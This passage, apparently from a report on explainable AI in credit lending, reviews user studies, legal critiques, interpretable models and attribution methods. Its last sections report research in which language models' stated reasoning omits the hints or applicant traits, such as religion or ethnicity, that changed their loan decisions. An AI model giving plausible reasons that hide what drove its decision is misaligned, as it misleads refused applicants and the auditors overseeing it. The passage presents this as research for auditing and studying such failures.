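Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) studied those conclusions in *Explanation Navigator*. They trained a neural network on real credit data and presented it as a system that scores requests for a higher credit card limit. They interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning and showed them three explanations of one applicant's score. The first was a feature attribution, which gives each feature a number for its contribution to the score. The second was a counterfactual explanation, which lists the smallest changes needed for a better score. The third was a set of curves showing how the score would change if one feature changed and the others stayed the same.

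The participants generally understood what each explanation stated. But they were also asked questions that the explanation did not contain enough information to answer, and they rarely noticed. Seven of the nine assumed that the features in the counterfactual explanation had mattered most to the original score. All nine ranked the features by the shape or steepness of the curves, which do not measure how much a feature contributed to the current score.

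In the loan example, income added 48 points to the score and missed payments took off 20. But an applicant who reads that earning €350 more a month would have secured the loan may well conclude that low income was the main reason for the refusal.

Xuan and colleagues next showed the participants all three explanations side by side, so that the correct answers were somewhere on the screen. Many kept their earlier misreadings. One participant had used the curves to rank the features, saw that the feature attribution seemed to match, and took this as proof that the curves were the right explanation to use. Another couldn't make sense of the attribution and ignored it.

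The researchers then ran an online experiment with 316 people, using only the feature attributions and the curves. Each participant answered ten questions about new applicants. The explanation contained the answer to four of them, and for the other six the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation". People who had seen only feature attributions answered 67.6% of the answerable questions correctly, but recognised only 28.7% of the unanswerable ones. With the curves, people recognised only 16.4% of the unanswerable questions.

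Other groups had practised with a chatbot beforehand. One version told them when an explanation could not answer their question, and why. A fuller version also showed them an explanation that could answer it.

| Correctly recognised as unanswerable | Feature attribution | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that stated the explanation's limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot that also supplied a suitable explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

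These are large gains, especially as nobody could consult the chatbot during the test. Some of the improvement may come from extra practice, because the chatbot groups had to ask at least ten questions and spent about six minutes longer on the study. They may also have learned to choose "cannot tell" more often. That can't explain all of the improvement, because people who had used the fuller chatbot also did better on answerable questions about attributions, getting 80.4% right. They still missed more than a third of the unanswerable questions.

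Clearer explanations may make this problem worse. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) found that people were most likely to over-interpret the explanations they understood best. Counterfactual explanations were harder for participants to understand but less likely to mislead them. The nine interviews suggest the opposite about counterfactuals, but the sample is too small to settle the matter.

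*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), a loan study, also found that people understood counterfactual explanations less well than feature-based ones. Eight participants called the feature-based explanations helpful, but twelve complained that they were hard to understand and gave no reasoning behind the rules.

### More information and worse judgement

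A large experiment for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) suggests that adding what a selective explanation left out can backfire. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) asked 8,860 UK adults to each judge five invented credit decisions. Participants imagined being the applicant, treated the applicant's profile as correct, and accepted or challenged each decision. Some decisions were wrong because the algorithm had used incorrect data, and others because its logic was flawed. Participants earned money for correct answers.

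The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of four kinds of explanation:

- an overview of all the data available to the algorithm
- the features that were important to its decisions
- a combination of the two
- the same combination with the exact rule for deciding whether the applicant was creditworthy

The overview of the data worked best on average. It helped people notice flawed logic, such as the algorithm's failure to use a relevant fact about the applicant, but made them worse at noticing incorrect data. This counts against the idea that a refused applicant could quickly spot somebody else's missed payment in a list of the data the bank used. Belton and colleagues suggest that a single wrong entry is harder to find when there is more to read. A real applicant has an advantage over the participants, who were checking a stranger's details, but may also have to check a much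 longer file.

People who received more information about the algorithm's inner workings felt more confident in their ability to challenge its decisions, but on average they were worse at judging those decisions. The researchers hypothesize that telling people a rule may lead them to check whether the algorithm followed it and distract them from asking whether the rule is good. The study used a simplified credit algorithm. Because every participant received some explanation, the experiment also can't show whether explaining a decision is better than giving no explanation.

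The results show that asking customers whether a letter is helpful is a poor test. A bank would learn more by giving sample letters, some with planted errors, to people like its applicants and seeing what they conclude. The bank should also ask questions the letter doesn't answer, as Xuan and colleagues did.

Results from one setting may not carry over to another. In a study of student admissions, Cheng and colleagues found that interactive explanations, which let people explore how inputs affect an output, improved laypeople's understanding. Bove and colleagues later found the opposite with car insurance. *Information That Matters* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024) reports both results and also cites a survey about a financial robo-adviser in which feature attributions did not improve users' understanding.

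### What people want to know

In most of these experiments, researchers decide in advance what to explain, but Schmude and colleagues let participants choose. They interviewed 24 people with little or no experience of AI, each about one of two systems, and asked them to vote on whether to adopt it. One was an algorithm that predicted the job prospects of unemployed people in Austria, which the public employment agency had commissioned but never used live. The other was a wristband that raises an alarm when an older person falls. The participants included job-seekers, retired people, employment counsellors and care workers. They had 30 minutes to ask whatever they liked, and a researcher answered aloud.

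Many of the participants' questions concerned matters outside the model, such as why an institution wanted the system, who was responsible for it, how people could misuse it, what it would cost and whether using it was right. None of these appear in the earlier question bank drawn from interviews with designers. Participants who saw high risks tended to ask about the intentions behind a system, while those who saw low risks tended to ask how it worked. Eleven of the twelve people who considered the wristband voted to adopt it. Five people voted for the employment algorithm, six voted against it and one recorded no vote.

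The researchers use a distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett to describe the explanations people wanted. One can explain why an alarm clock buzzes by its circuit, by its function of waking someone at a set time, or by its owner's wish not to be late for work. A bank could explain a refusal by the sum of the points, by the scorecard's function of ranking applicants by risk, or by the bank's wish to avoid losses. Explanation methods mostly provide the first kind, but someone who distrusts the bank may care more about its motives.

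The answers made participants more confident, but they still had trouble finding relevant information and judging how well they understood it. Some tried to leave the understanding to others. These interviews are better evidence of what people ask before an institution adopts a system than of what they ask after a refusal. In Xuan and colleagues' chatbot sessions, where participants looked at individual scores, 77.5% of questions went beyond the explanation on the screen. For feature attributions, the most common of these questions was what the applicant could change. People seem to want a justification when voting on a system and are more likely to want recourse when looking at a disappointing score.

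### Research that joins law and explainable AI

Lawyers have also found such explanations inadequate. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), legal experts assessed explanations of a bank's automated decisions. Most found them unhelpful for understanding the decision and unsuitable for judging whether it was lawful. They also found them hard to understand and lacking information that the law requires. They saw no conflict between the bank's interests and its customers' in providing such explanations.

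Part of the trouble is that computer scientists often treat an explanation as a description of a model, whereas lawyers treat it as a means of holding someone to account. Fresz, Brajovic and colleagues (2024) tried to connect the two fields by deriving requirements for explanation methods from several areas of European and German law, including data protection, fiduciary duties and product liability. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a 2026 systematic review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber found that most of the academic literature meant to connect law and explainable AI fails to do so.

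Legislation leaves much of this work to organisations. Hospes, Müller and colleagues (2025) observe in *Enlightenment 4.0* that Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions but does not specify what information it must contain. They add that the employees who receive requests for explanations often don't know how to handle them.

Górski draws a more radical conclusion in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026). He argues that technical explanations of credit scores add layers of complexity that make decisions harder to understand, and create a "regulatory fiction" in which a lender formally complies with transparency rules to no real effect. He thinks only "justifiable AI" can fulfil the promise of a right to explanation for consumers. This is a fair criticism of the letter with the formula. But a justification can also misrepresent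 how a decision was made, so someone still has to compare the stated reason with what the scorecard calculated and what any human reviewer did.

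## How explainability differs between predictive models

Checking the bank's stated reason against its scorecard takes a few minutes with a calculator. Many predictive models can't be checked this way because nobody can follow how they combine the features. The table below lists models from most to least readable.

| Type of model | What someone with the model can know exactly | What they can only estimate |
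|---|---|---|
| Rules and scorecards | Every step, and the points each feature added or took away | Nothing about the calculation |
| Small decision trees | Each question the model applied to the case, and the answer | Nothing about the calculation |
| Additive models | The score for every value of every feature | Nothing about the calculation, though the curves may be too irregular to make sense of |
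| Boosted tree ensembles | The output for any data, including altered data | How much each feature contributed |
| Neural networks | The output for any data, including altered data | How much each feature contributed, and what the steps inside the network represent |

### Rules and scorecards

A rule such as "refuse anyone who is currently bankrupt" needs no further explanation. A scorecard requires a little arithmetic but is just as open to inspection. Logistic regression, the usual method for building scorecards, became the industry default by the 1990s, and according to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) it still is in regulated retail lending.

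Even with a complete calculation, the bank has to compare the applicant with other people to identify the main reason for a refusal. The applicant's income scored 48 points, but whether that is a strength or a weakness depends on other people's incomes. Suppose the bank has the averages for two groups.

| | Applicant | Just above the pass mark | Difference in points | All applicants | Difference in points |
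|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | €2,400 | €2,200 | +4 | €2,300 | +2 |
| Monthly debt repayments | €600 | €600 | 0 | €500 | −3 |
| Missed payments | 2 | 1 | −10 | 1.5 | −5 |
| Months at address | 6 | 12 | −3 | 20 | −7 |
| Total points | 53 | 62 | −9 | 66 | −13 |

Each difference in points is the gap between the applicant's value and the group average, multiplied by the feature's weight in the formula. For example, the applicant has lived at the current address for 14 months less than average, which lowers the score by 7 points at half a point per month.

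The applicant lost the most points on missed payments when compared with people who only just qualified, but on time at address when compared with everyone who applied. Both columns are exact and each adds up to the full gap in points, so further study of the scorecard could not show which is the true main reason. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) points out that official US guidance on the reasons lenders must give for a refusal offers both comparisons as examples.

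The choice could determine whether the applicant gets the loan. One of the missed payments might really be another customer's, and the applicant would have a reason to check the file for that error only if the letter mentioned missed payments and not just time at address.

### Small trees and additive models

A decision tree sorts cases by a series of questions. A hypothetical tree might refuse applicants who have missed more than one payment and whose debt repayments exceed €500 a month. An applicant's path through the tree explains the output exactly, but it works as an explanation only while the tree is small. Ordinary training methods don't aim for the smallest tree, because they pick one question at a time. Newer algorithms search for the best possible sparse tree. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* that models designed to be this compact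 took significantly longer to train, which they call an "interpretability tax".

An additive model gives each feature its own score and sums the scores:

g(y) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here β₀ is a constant, each f is a curve that converts one feature into a score, and g puts the prediction y on a suitable scale. The invented scorecard is an additive model whose curves are all straight lines. In a more flexible additive model, the score might fall steeply with the first missed payment and hardly at all after the fourth. Some additive models also include terms for pairs of features, so that high debt can count for more when income is low. The best-known version, the explainable boosting machine (EBM), learns its curves from many small trees.

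Pair terms can greatly improve accuracy, but the gain depends on the dataset. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, compared models on six datasets. On the bicycle hire dataset, the typical error was 141.9 for a purely linear model, 99.8 for an EBM with one curve per feature, and 49.4 for an EBM with pairs. On a diabetes dataset, the same three models had an 82.5%, 82.9% and 83.1% chance, respectively, of ranking a random person with the condition above a random person without it.

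Koike mainly objects that people call these models readable when their curves often aren't. An EBM's curves can be so jagged that an expert can't tell whether they make sense. His alternative restricts each pair of features to a single smooth hill or valley. To predict whether a passenger survived the sinking of the Titanic, one such model adds a constant and three scores. For one passenger, the total was about −1.92, and the model predicted death because the total was negative. With 15 hills and valleys, his method was roughly as accurate as additive models without pairs, and its error on the bicycle data was 66.0. A lender that adopts an additive model should therefore look at the curves before promising an understandable explanation.

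### Boosted tree ensembles, LIME and Shapley values

A boosted ensemble adds up the outputs of a long series of trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Somebody could trace an applicant's path through all several hundred trees, but the result would be a list of thousands of questions. The model also has no table of weights to show a regulator.

The bank can find out exactly how a change in the data affects the output by running the model again. If it changes the missed payments from 2 to 1 and the output crosses the pass mark, correcting that entry would have changed the result. But it needs a post hoc method to say how much each feature contributed.

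One widely used method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), approximates the complex model with a simple one that only has to match it on cases similar to the one being explained.

1. The software makes many altered copies of the applicant's data, with somewhat different incomes, debts and so on.
2. It runs the complex model on every copy.
3. It gives more weight to the copies that most resemble the applicant.
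4. It fits a simple formula, usually a weighted sum of the features, that reproduces the complex model's outputs as closely as possible.
5. It presents the weights in that formula as the explanation.

An analyst must decide how much the copies may vary and what counts as resembling the applicant. These settings matter for trees because their outputs change in steps. Very similar copies may all get the same score, which makes every feature look irrelevant, while more varied copies can blur several steps into one slope.

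Shapley values take a different approach. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint effort fairly among the people who took part. Applied to a model, they divide the difference between the applicant's output and that of a reference person among the features. The software starts with the reference person's data and switches the features to the applicant's values one at a time, noting how far the output moves at each switch. It does this for every possible order and averages the results. For feature j, the formula is:

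φⱼ = (1/n!) × Σ [v(P ∪ {j}) − v(P)]

The sum runs over all n! orders of the n features. P is the set of features that switch before j in a given order, and v(P) is the model's output when the features in P have the applicant's values and all others have the reference person's.

An example from Shanklin and colleagues shows why the order matters. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5, whatever else is in the file. Of credit history and credit use, the first to switch leaves the score unchanged and the second raises it by 4. Each switches after the other in half of the orders, so each gets a Shapley value of 2. The four values, 2, 2, 3 and 2.5, add up to the full difference of 9.5.

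For the invented scorecard, the order makes no difference, and the Shapley values are the point differences in the table above. The comparison group therefore matters for complex models too. The popular SHAP software typically averages over many reference people from the training data.

With 20 features, there are more than a million combinations to try, so software often relies on sampling or shortcuts. Some combinations also describe people who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of credit history, and the model's output for them may be meaningless. Despite these problems, boosted trees explained with SHAP are increasingly common in credit scoring research, according to *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025).

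### Neural networks on tables and images

A neural network passes data through layers of weighted sums, with a simple non-linear step after each layer. No single weight corresponds to anything like a rule about missed payments.

Neural networks for tabular data have changed a great deal since 2025, and the strongest are now "tabular foundation models", which learn from huge numbers of artificial datasets. A bank using one would supply past borrowers' records along with the new application, rather than train the network on those records, and the network would compare them to make its prediction. The prediction for an applicant therefore depends on which records the bank included, so an auditor also needs those records to reproduce it. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) points out that research into explaining these models mostly measures the importance of features after the fact, which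 does not reveal the mechanism. That study examined the inside of one such network and found signs of structured computation, but this does not yet give a bank a reason it could put in a letter to an applicant.

For images, the features are pixels, and the usual explanation is a heat map. Suppose a network labels a chest X-ray as showing pneumonia.

1. The software calculates the gradient, which is how much the score for "pneumonia" would change if each pixel became very slightly brighter.
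2. It colours each pixel by the size of that number.
3. It lays the colours over the X-ray, so that the areas with the most influence stand out.

Raw gradients tend to produce speckled maps. SmoothGrad, one refinement, adds random noise to the image many times and averages the gradients. Another, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline image b, often entirely black, and gradually turns it into the real image x. The contribution of pixel j is:

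(xⱼ − bⱼ) × the average gradient for pixel j along the way

A black pixel in the X-ray has the same value as the black baseline, so its contribution is always zero, even if the network relies on that area being dark. The gradient is exact, but only for tiny changes in brightness. A bright patch on the map shows where the network is sensitive but not what it responds to there, which might be diseased tissue or a hospital's watermark.

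### When explanation methods disagree

Practitioners often run several explanation methods on the same output and get different results. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One interviewee described a loan refusal where a bankruptcy made refusal more likely according to one explanation and less likely according to another.

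The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and several based on gradients, on datasets of criminal defendants, German loan applicants, news articles and photographs. For the defendant and loan data, which were in tables, the methods disagreed at least as much with a neural network as with logistic regression. They disagreed more on the loan data, which had 20 features, than on the defendant data, which had seven. For news articles, most pairs of methods agreed on the rank of fewer than 10% of the most important words. For photographs, LIME and SHAP ranked regions of an image very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90, but Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad showed almost no agreement when ranking individual pixels, with a correlation of 0.001.

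Some of this disagreement would remain even if every method worked perfectly, because the methods measure different things. In the invented scorecard, the gradient is the list of weights, on which debt repayments rank first, at 30 points per thousand euros. LIME would recover the same weights if it used the features in their original units. Another common method multiplies each weight by the applicant's own figure, which puts income first, with 48 points. Shapley values put either missed payments or time at address first, depending on the comparison group. Each of the four features can therefore rank first under a correct calculation.

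In addition to these differences, explanations of complex models can contain approximation errors, and nobody has a formula to check them against. Krishna and colleagues showed about 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses about how they resolve such conflicts, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do. They chose SHAP in two-thirds of the disagreements that involved it, which may show only that it is well known.

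*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. This would make the letters easier to write, but it would not prove that the explanations are faithful, since two methods can agree and both be wrong. Whoever produces post hoc explanations may also be able to manipulate them.

### What feature attributions cannot establish

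A mathematical result limits what anyone can infer from even the most carefully calculated feature attribution. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods with two properties. A method is "complete" if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the case and its average output for the reference data. It is "linear" if, whenever a model adds up separate scores for its features, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's score. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties, which is why many people consider them more trustworthy.

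Suppose an analyst uses such an attribution to judge whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output. Sensitivity and specificity are the chances of giving the right answer when the truth is one or the other, taken for the least favourable model of each kind. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves 50% on both, so the analyst can't be sure of doing better than guessing. The theorem applies to any class of models that can freely combine a few straight-line pieces, including neural networks of reasonable size.

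Suppose a complex model gives an applicant's income 50 points and the average applicant's income 40. The attribution for income is +10, whether an extra €100 a month would raise the applicant's 50 points to 55 or lower them to 45. The attribution compares the applicant with other people, whereas advice on what to change depends on how small changes to the applicant's own figures would affect the score.

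An attribution of zero does not show that a feature has no effect, because a small change in the feature can still change the output sharply. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that made this mistake when it took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on the measured benefit of treatment.

This theorem covers the worst case, so real models may not be as hard to explain. To find out, the researchers trained neural networks on real tables and images, then tested whether SHAP and Integrated Gradients could show in which direction to change a feature and whether the output was sensitive to it at all. Both methods performed close to random guessing. Gradients and LIME could do better on simple tables, but no method clearly beat chance on images. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) adds that attributions to single features can fail even for very simple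 functions when some features are correlated, and suggests attributing importance to groups of features instead.

The theorem does not cover linear models, for which most attribution methods give the right answer. For complex models, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly. A bank that wants to know whether a higher income would help an applicant can enter one and look at the result. This is more dependable than inferring the answer from an attribution, and it works on any model the bank can run. Counterfactual explanations use queries like this.

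### Tests of faithfulness that contradict each other

When explanation methods disagree, an auditor might use one of the many tests researchers have devised to judge which explanation is the most faithful. However, Shanklin and colleagues prove that three well-known tests can rank the same explanations in opposite orders.

In one example, a model with four features gives a case a score of 20. Resetting the features to a baseline one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three explanations of the score differ in how they assign importance to the features.

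| Importance given to features 1 to 4 | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Infidelity measures how badly the importance numbers predict the change in the score when a feature changes. Sufficiency measures how much of the score disappears if the model gets only the two features the explanation ranks highest, and comprehensiveness measures how much disappears if only those two are missing. Each explanation does best on one test. The first does best on infidelity, because it predicts all four drops perfectly, but worst on the other two.

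Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement. A list of two features might mean that the output depended on them, or that they were enough to produce it, and one can be true while the other is false. An evaluator has to decide what the explanation means, which alternative cases to compare and how to combine the comparisons. The purpose of the explanation can guide these choices. This seems right. If a bank describes its explanations as faithful, an auditor can ask which test it used and why that test suits letters to refused customers, and the bank should be able to answer.

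The researchers apply this to a procedure for selecting the reasons in refusal letters. Nair and colleagues at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed it in 2022, and the company filed a patent application for it. The procedure groups related features into factors, such as credit history, and compares the refused applicant with an approved reference profile. It then calculates a Shapley value for each factor and picks the largest.

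Nair and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a reference profile in the most favourable quarter on every feature. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the borderline between approval and refusal, which the procedure also permits. The letter is supposed to explain why the bank refused the applicant instead of approving them, and a borderline case represents the standard the applicant missed. By this argument, the bank with the invented scorecard should compare the applicant with those just above its pass mark and name missed payments in the letter.

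The Shapley values themselves are harder to defend. In the example with the four risk factors, a letter limited to two reasons would name late payments (3) and recent credit applications (2.5), because credit history and credit use get only 2 each. Yet correcting the figure for credit use alone would lower the risk score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the letter. If that figure was wrong, nothing in the letter would lead the applicant to check it.

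Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone does not always work, however. Suppose a model imposes a penalty if either of two factors is bad, and both are. Fixing one leaves the penalty in place, so this ranking would give neither factor any weight. Shanklin and colleagues offer no replacement rule, but they ask anyone who ranks reasons by Shapley values to explain why shares of a joint effect should decide what a customer is told.

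### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that organisations should avoid these problems by not using black boxes for important decisions. She thinks trying to explain black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could do great harm. An explanation that matched a black box perfectly could replace it. Any simpler explanation has to be wrong about some cases, and the people affected can't tell whether theirs is one of them. An interpretable model doesn't have this problem because its calculation is the explanation.

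Rudin also proposes that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision that deeply affects people's lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model is about as accurate. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a book-length survey, summarises this rule and expects that black boxes would rarely, if ever, meet it. The rule sensibly puts the burden of proof on the organisation that wants the complex model, because it has the data and the people it refuses do not.

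Readable models still pose difficulties. The scorecard has no single main reason for a refusal, and Koike's jagged curves show that a model that is transparent in principle can still baffle people. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which supposedly interpretable models made people worse at noticing and correcting the model's mistakes. But people arguing over a readable model can start from an agreed calculation, whereas with a black box they first have to estimate it.

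### How much accuracy an interpretable model costs

The usual objection to Rudin is that complex models predict better. If a black box approves more people who will repay and refuses more who won't, insisting on a scorecard harms some applicants so that others can get an explanation. The strength of this objection depends on how much more accurate the black box is.

Older evidence suggested that the accuracy gap between simple and complex models was small. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites work by Hand from more than 15 years earlier, in which simple models often achieved over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of 16 drug-research tasks in which opaque ensembles were more accurate than interpretable models,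 but by a limited margin. Billa and colleagues likewise cite a comparison by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Billa and colleagues' own benchmark covers 216 datasets but only interpretable models, so it can't measure the gap. It does show that no interpretable method is reliably best at sorting cases into two classes, so a bank that tries just one may overestimate how much accuracy it would lose by using an interpretable model.

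*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) found practically no gap. An EBM scored 0.8430 at identifying people with heart disease, compared with 0.8439 for CatBoost, a boosted tree ensemble, and 0.8440 for a tabular foundation model. The EBM took a tenth of a second to score 88,413 people, and the foundation model took about 19 minutes. As the title indicates, reported accuracy in this field depends much more on leakage, meaning input data that give away the answer, than on the type of model.

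Broader benchmarks show a larger gap, and it has grown. TabArena is a public leaderboard that tests methods on 51 datasets from many fields. In one *TabArena* (2025) ranking, tuned boosted trees were close behind the leading neural networks. By autumn 2026, foundation models had moved well ahead, according to the standings reproduced in *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026). The leaderboard reports each method's room for improvement, which is roughly the percentage by which the best method's error was lower on the average dataset.

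| Method | Type | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|
| LimiX-2 | Foundation model | 3.3% |
| CatBoost, tuned | Boosted trees | 16.9% |
| EBM, tuned | Additive model | 21.2% |

The additive model is close behind boosted trees, until recently the main competition, but far behind LimiX-2. Simple linear models do worse still. On the 98 classification datasets of another benchmark that Cheng and colleagues report, a tuned linear model had 32.2% room for improvement, compared with 20.8% for tuned CatBoost and 9.7% for the leading foundation model.

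These percentages can exaggerate practical differences, because they are relative to errors that may already be tiny. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) gives the example of a dataset on Polish company bankruptcies, where the best models have a better than 99.7% chance of ranking a random bankrupt company as riskier than a random solvent one. Halving the remaining error would look impressive on the leaderboard but change very few predictions. The averages are also a poor guide for any particular lender, whose data may resemble the diabetes dataset, where a linear model was nearly as good as anything else, or the bicycle data, where it performed very poorly.

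This evidence does not undermine Rudin's rule, but the expectation that black boxes would almost never pass it looks weaker than it did in 2021. On some datasets, an organisation could now show that the best interpretable models it tried are clearly less accurate than a black box. It would have to show this on its own data and in terms that matter to the people affected, such as how many more good borrowers would get loans. Foundation models make the comparison easy for a bank because they need no training on its records. The bank can run one only for comparison and keep its scorecard if the difference is small.

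If the difference is large, the bank still has options other than a black box. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* describes a method that uses trees to find important combinations of features, such as high debt with a short credit history, and adds them as terms to a logistic regression. The bank can still see the weight of every term, but its staff have more terms to explain to a refused applicant. *XNNTab* (2025) presents a neural network designed to be interpretable. It matched opaque models on several datasets but performed slightly worse than boosted trees on another.

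## Explanations written by language models

A bank could also use a large language model to explain a refusal in readable prose within seconds. A large language model is a neural network that developers train to continue a text, one short piece at a time. The bank might give the model the whole application and ask whether to lend and why, so that the model produces both the recommendation and the explanation. Or the bank might keep deciding with its scorecard and use the model only to write the letter. An auditor can compare that letter with the scorecard's 53 points, but if the language model recommended the refusal, there is no formula to compare its explanation with.

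### Why a fluent account can miss the cause

Suppose a language model recommends refusing an application and is then asked why. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that the model answers through a separate computation, whose input now includes the refusal. The model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, may contain information about what drove the refusal, but the second computation is not guaranteed to use it. The model could instead infer a plausible reason from the application and the refusal, as an outsider would. If the application shows two missed payments, for example, the model could cite them whether or not they affected its recommendation.

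Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can influence the answer because it comes first. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut such reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, and found that answers depended on it much more for some tasks than for others. Even reasoning that shapes the answer can omit a factor that influenced it. For example, an applicant's name might lead the model to describe their debts more harshly, and the model might then refuse the application because of the debts, without mentioning the name.

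Developers also train these models to produce coherent and helpful text, which makes their explanations convincing. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato et al., 2026) cites studies in which people often found a model's explanation persuasive even though its answer was wrong. It also reports that asking for an explanation can change the answer. A bank that tests a model without asking for explanations, then asks for them in use, may therefore give customers different decisions from the ones it tested.

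### Tests with planted hints

Researchers usually test a model's stated reasoning by asking the model the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint changed the answer, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning gives the hint as a reason.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues tested whether models' stated reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. In some prompts, the correct answer to each worked example was always in the same position. In others, an authority figure suggested an answer. These cues changed the models' answers, but the models' reasoning did not mention them.

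Developers have since trained "reasoning models" to think at length before answering. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic and their colleagues tested two of them with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025). When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it, so length is not evidence that an explanation is complete.

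*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), which also reports those figures, extended the test to 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Across 498 questions and 41,832 runs, the share of cases in which a model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did. When the hint was the user's own opinion, models acknowledged it only 53.9% of the time on average. The rates also depend on how researchers classify an acknowledgement. Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases and got results up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so small differences between studies are weak evidence that models differ.

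A model's reasoning can also mention influences that its visible answer omits. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the visible answer did not. Both mentioned it in 32.4%, and neither did in 11.8%. The study searched for keywords, so some of these mentions may not indicate that the hint had any effect. Still, a bank that keeps only the final answer would discard much of the evidence an auditor could use.

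A model's written reasoning is more likely to reveal what influenced its answer when the model needs that reasoning to reach the answer. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) compared simple and complex hints in eleven models. Every model followed some simple hints without mentioning them, some about ten times as often as others. This mostly disappeared with complex hints, except in Qwen3.5-122B. The finding is only partly reassuring for loan decisions, because a name or postcode can influence a model's answer without any intermediate steps.

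### Factors that affect loan decisions without being mentioned

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for such reactions in seven models' decisions about loans, job interviews and university places. The loan tests used 2,500 synthetic applications.

1. A language model reads a few applications and suggests what might influence the decision, such as religion or tone.
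2. For each suggestion, it writes two versions of many applications, one that emphasises the factor and one that removes it.
3. The model under test decides both versions and gives its reasoning.
4. Software counts the pairs with different decisions and tests whether they favour one version more often than chance would explain.
5. The researchers keep a factor only if the reasoning cites it in no more than 30% of the responses where the decision changed.

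Several factors passed the final step in the loan task.

| Version of the application favoured | Models affected | Increase in approval rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Proficient rather than poor English | 3 | 2.1 to 4.8 |
| Formal rather than informal tone | 2 | 3.3 to 4.4 |
| Female rather than male applicant | 5 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Minority rather than majority ethnicity | 2 | 2.0 to 6.0 |
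| Minority rather than majority religion | 1 | 3.7 |

In one pair of applications, a single sentence about religious affiliation changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. The model called the applicant's debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable concern when it refused the application, but said the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio when it approved it. Either explanation would look sensible on its own, so finding the problem requires running both versions.

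Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean any systematic shift, whether or not it is unfair. The edits may have changed more than the researchers intended, although a quality check removed 42% of the candidate factors. The method can only find factors that a person suggests or a model generates for testing.

A model's explanations can mention a factor often without accurately reporting its effect on the decision. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related concept in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In loan cases, Grok sometimes noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant. The study counts that as mentioning the factor, even if the background did affect the decision.

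### How well self-explanations predict a model's behaviour

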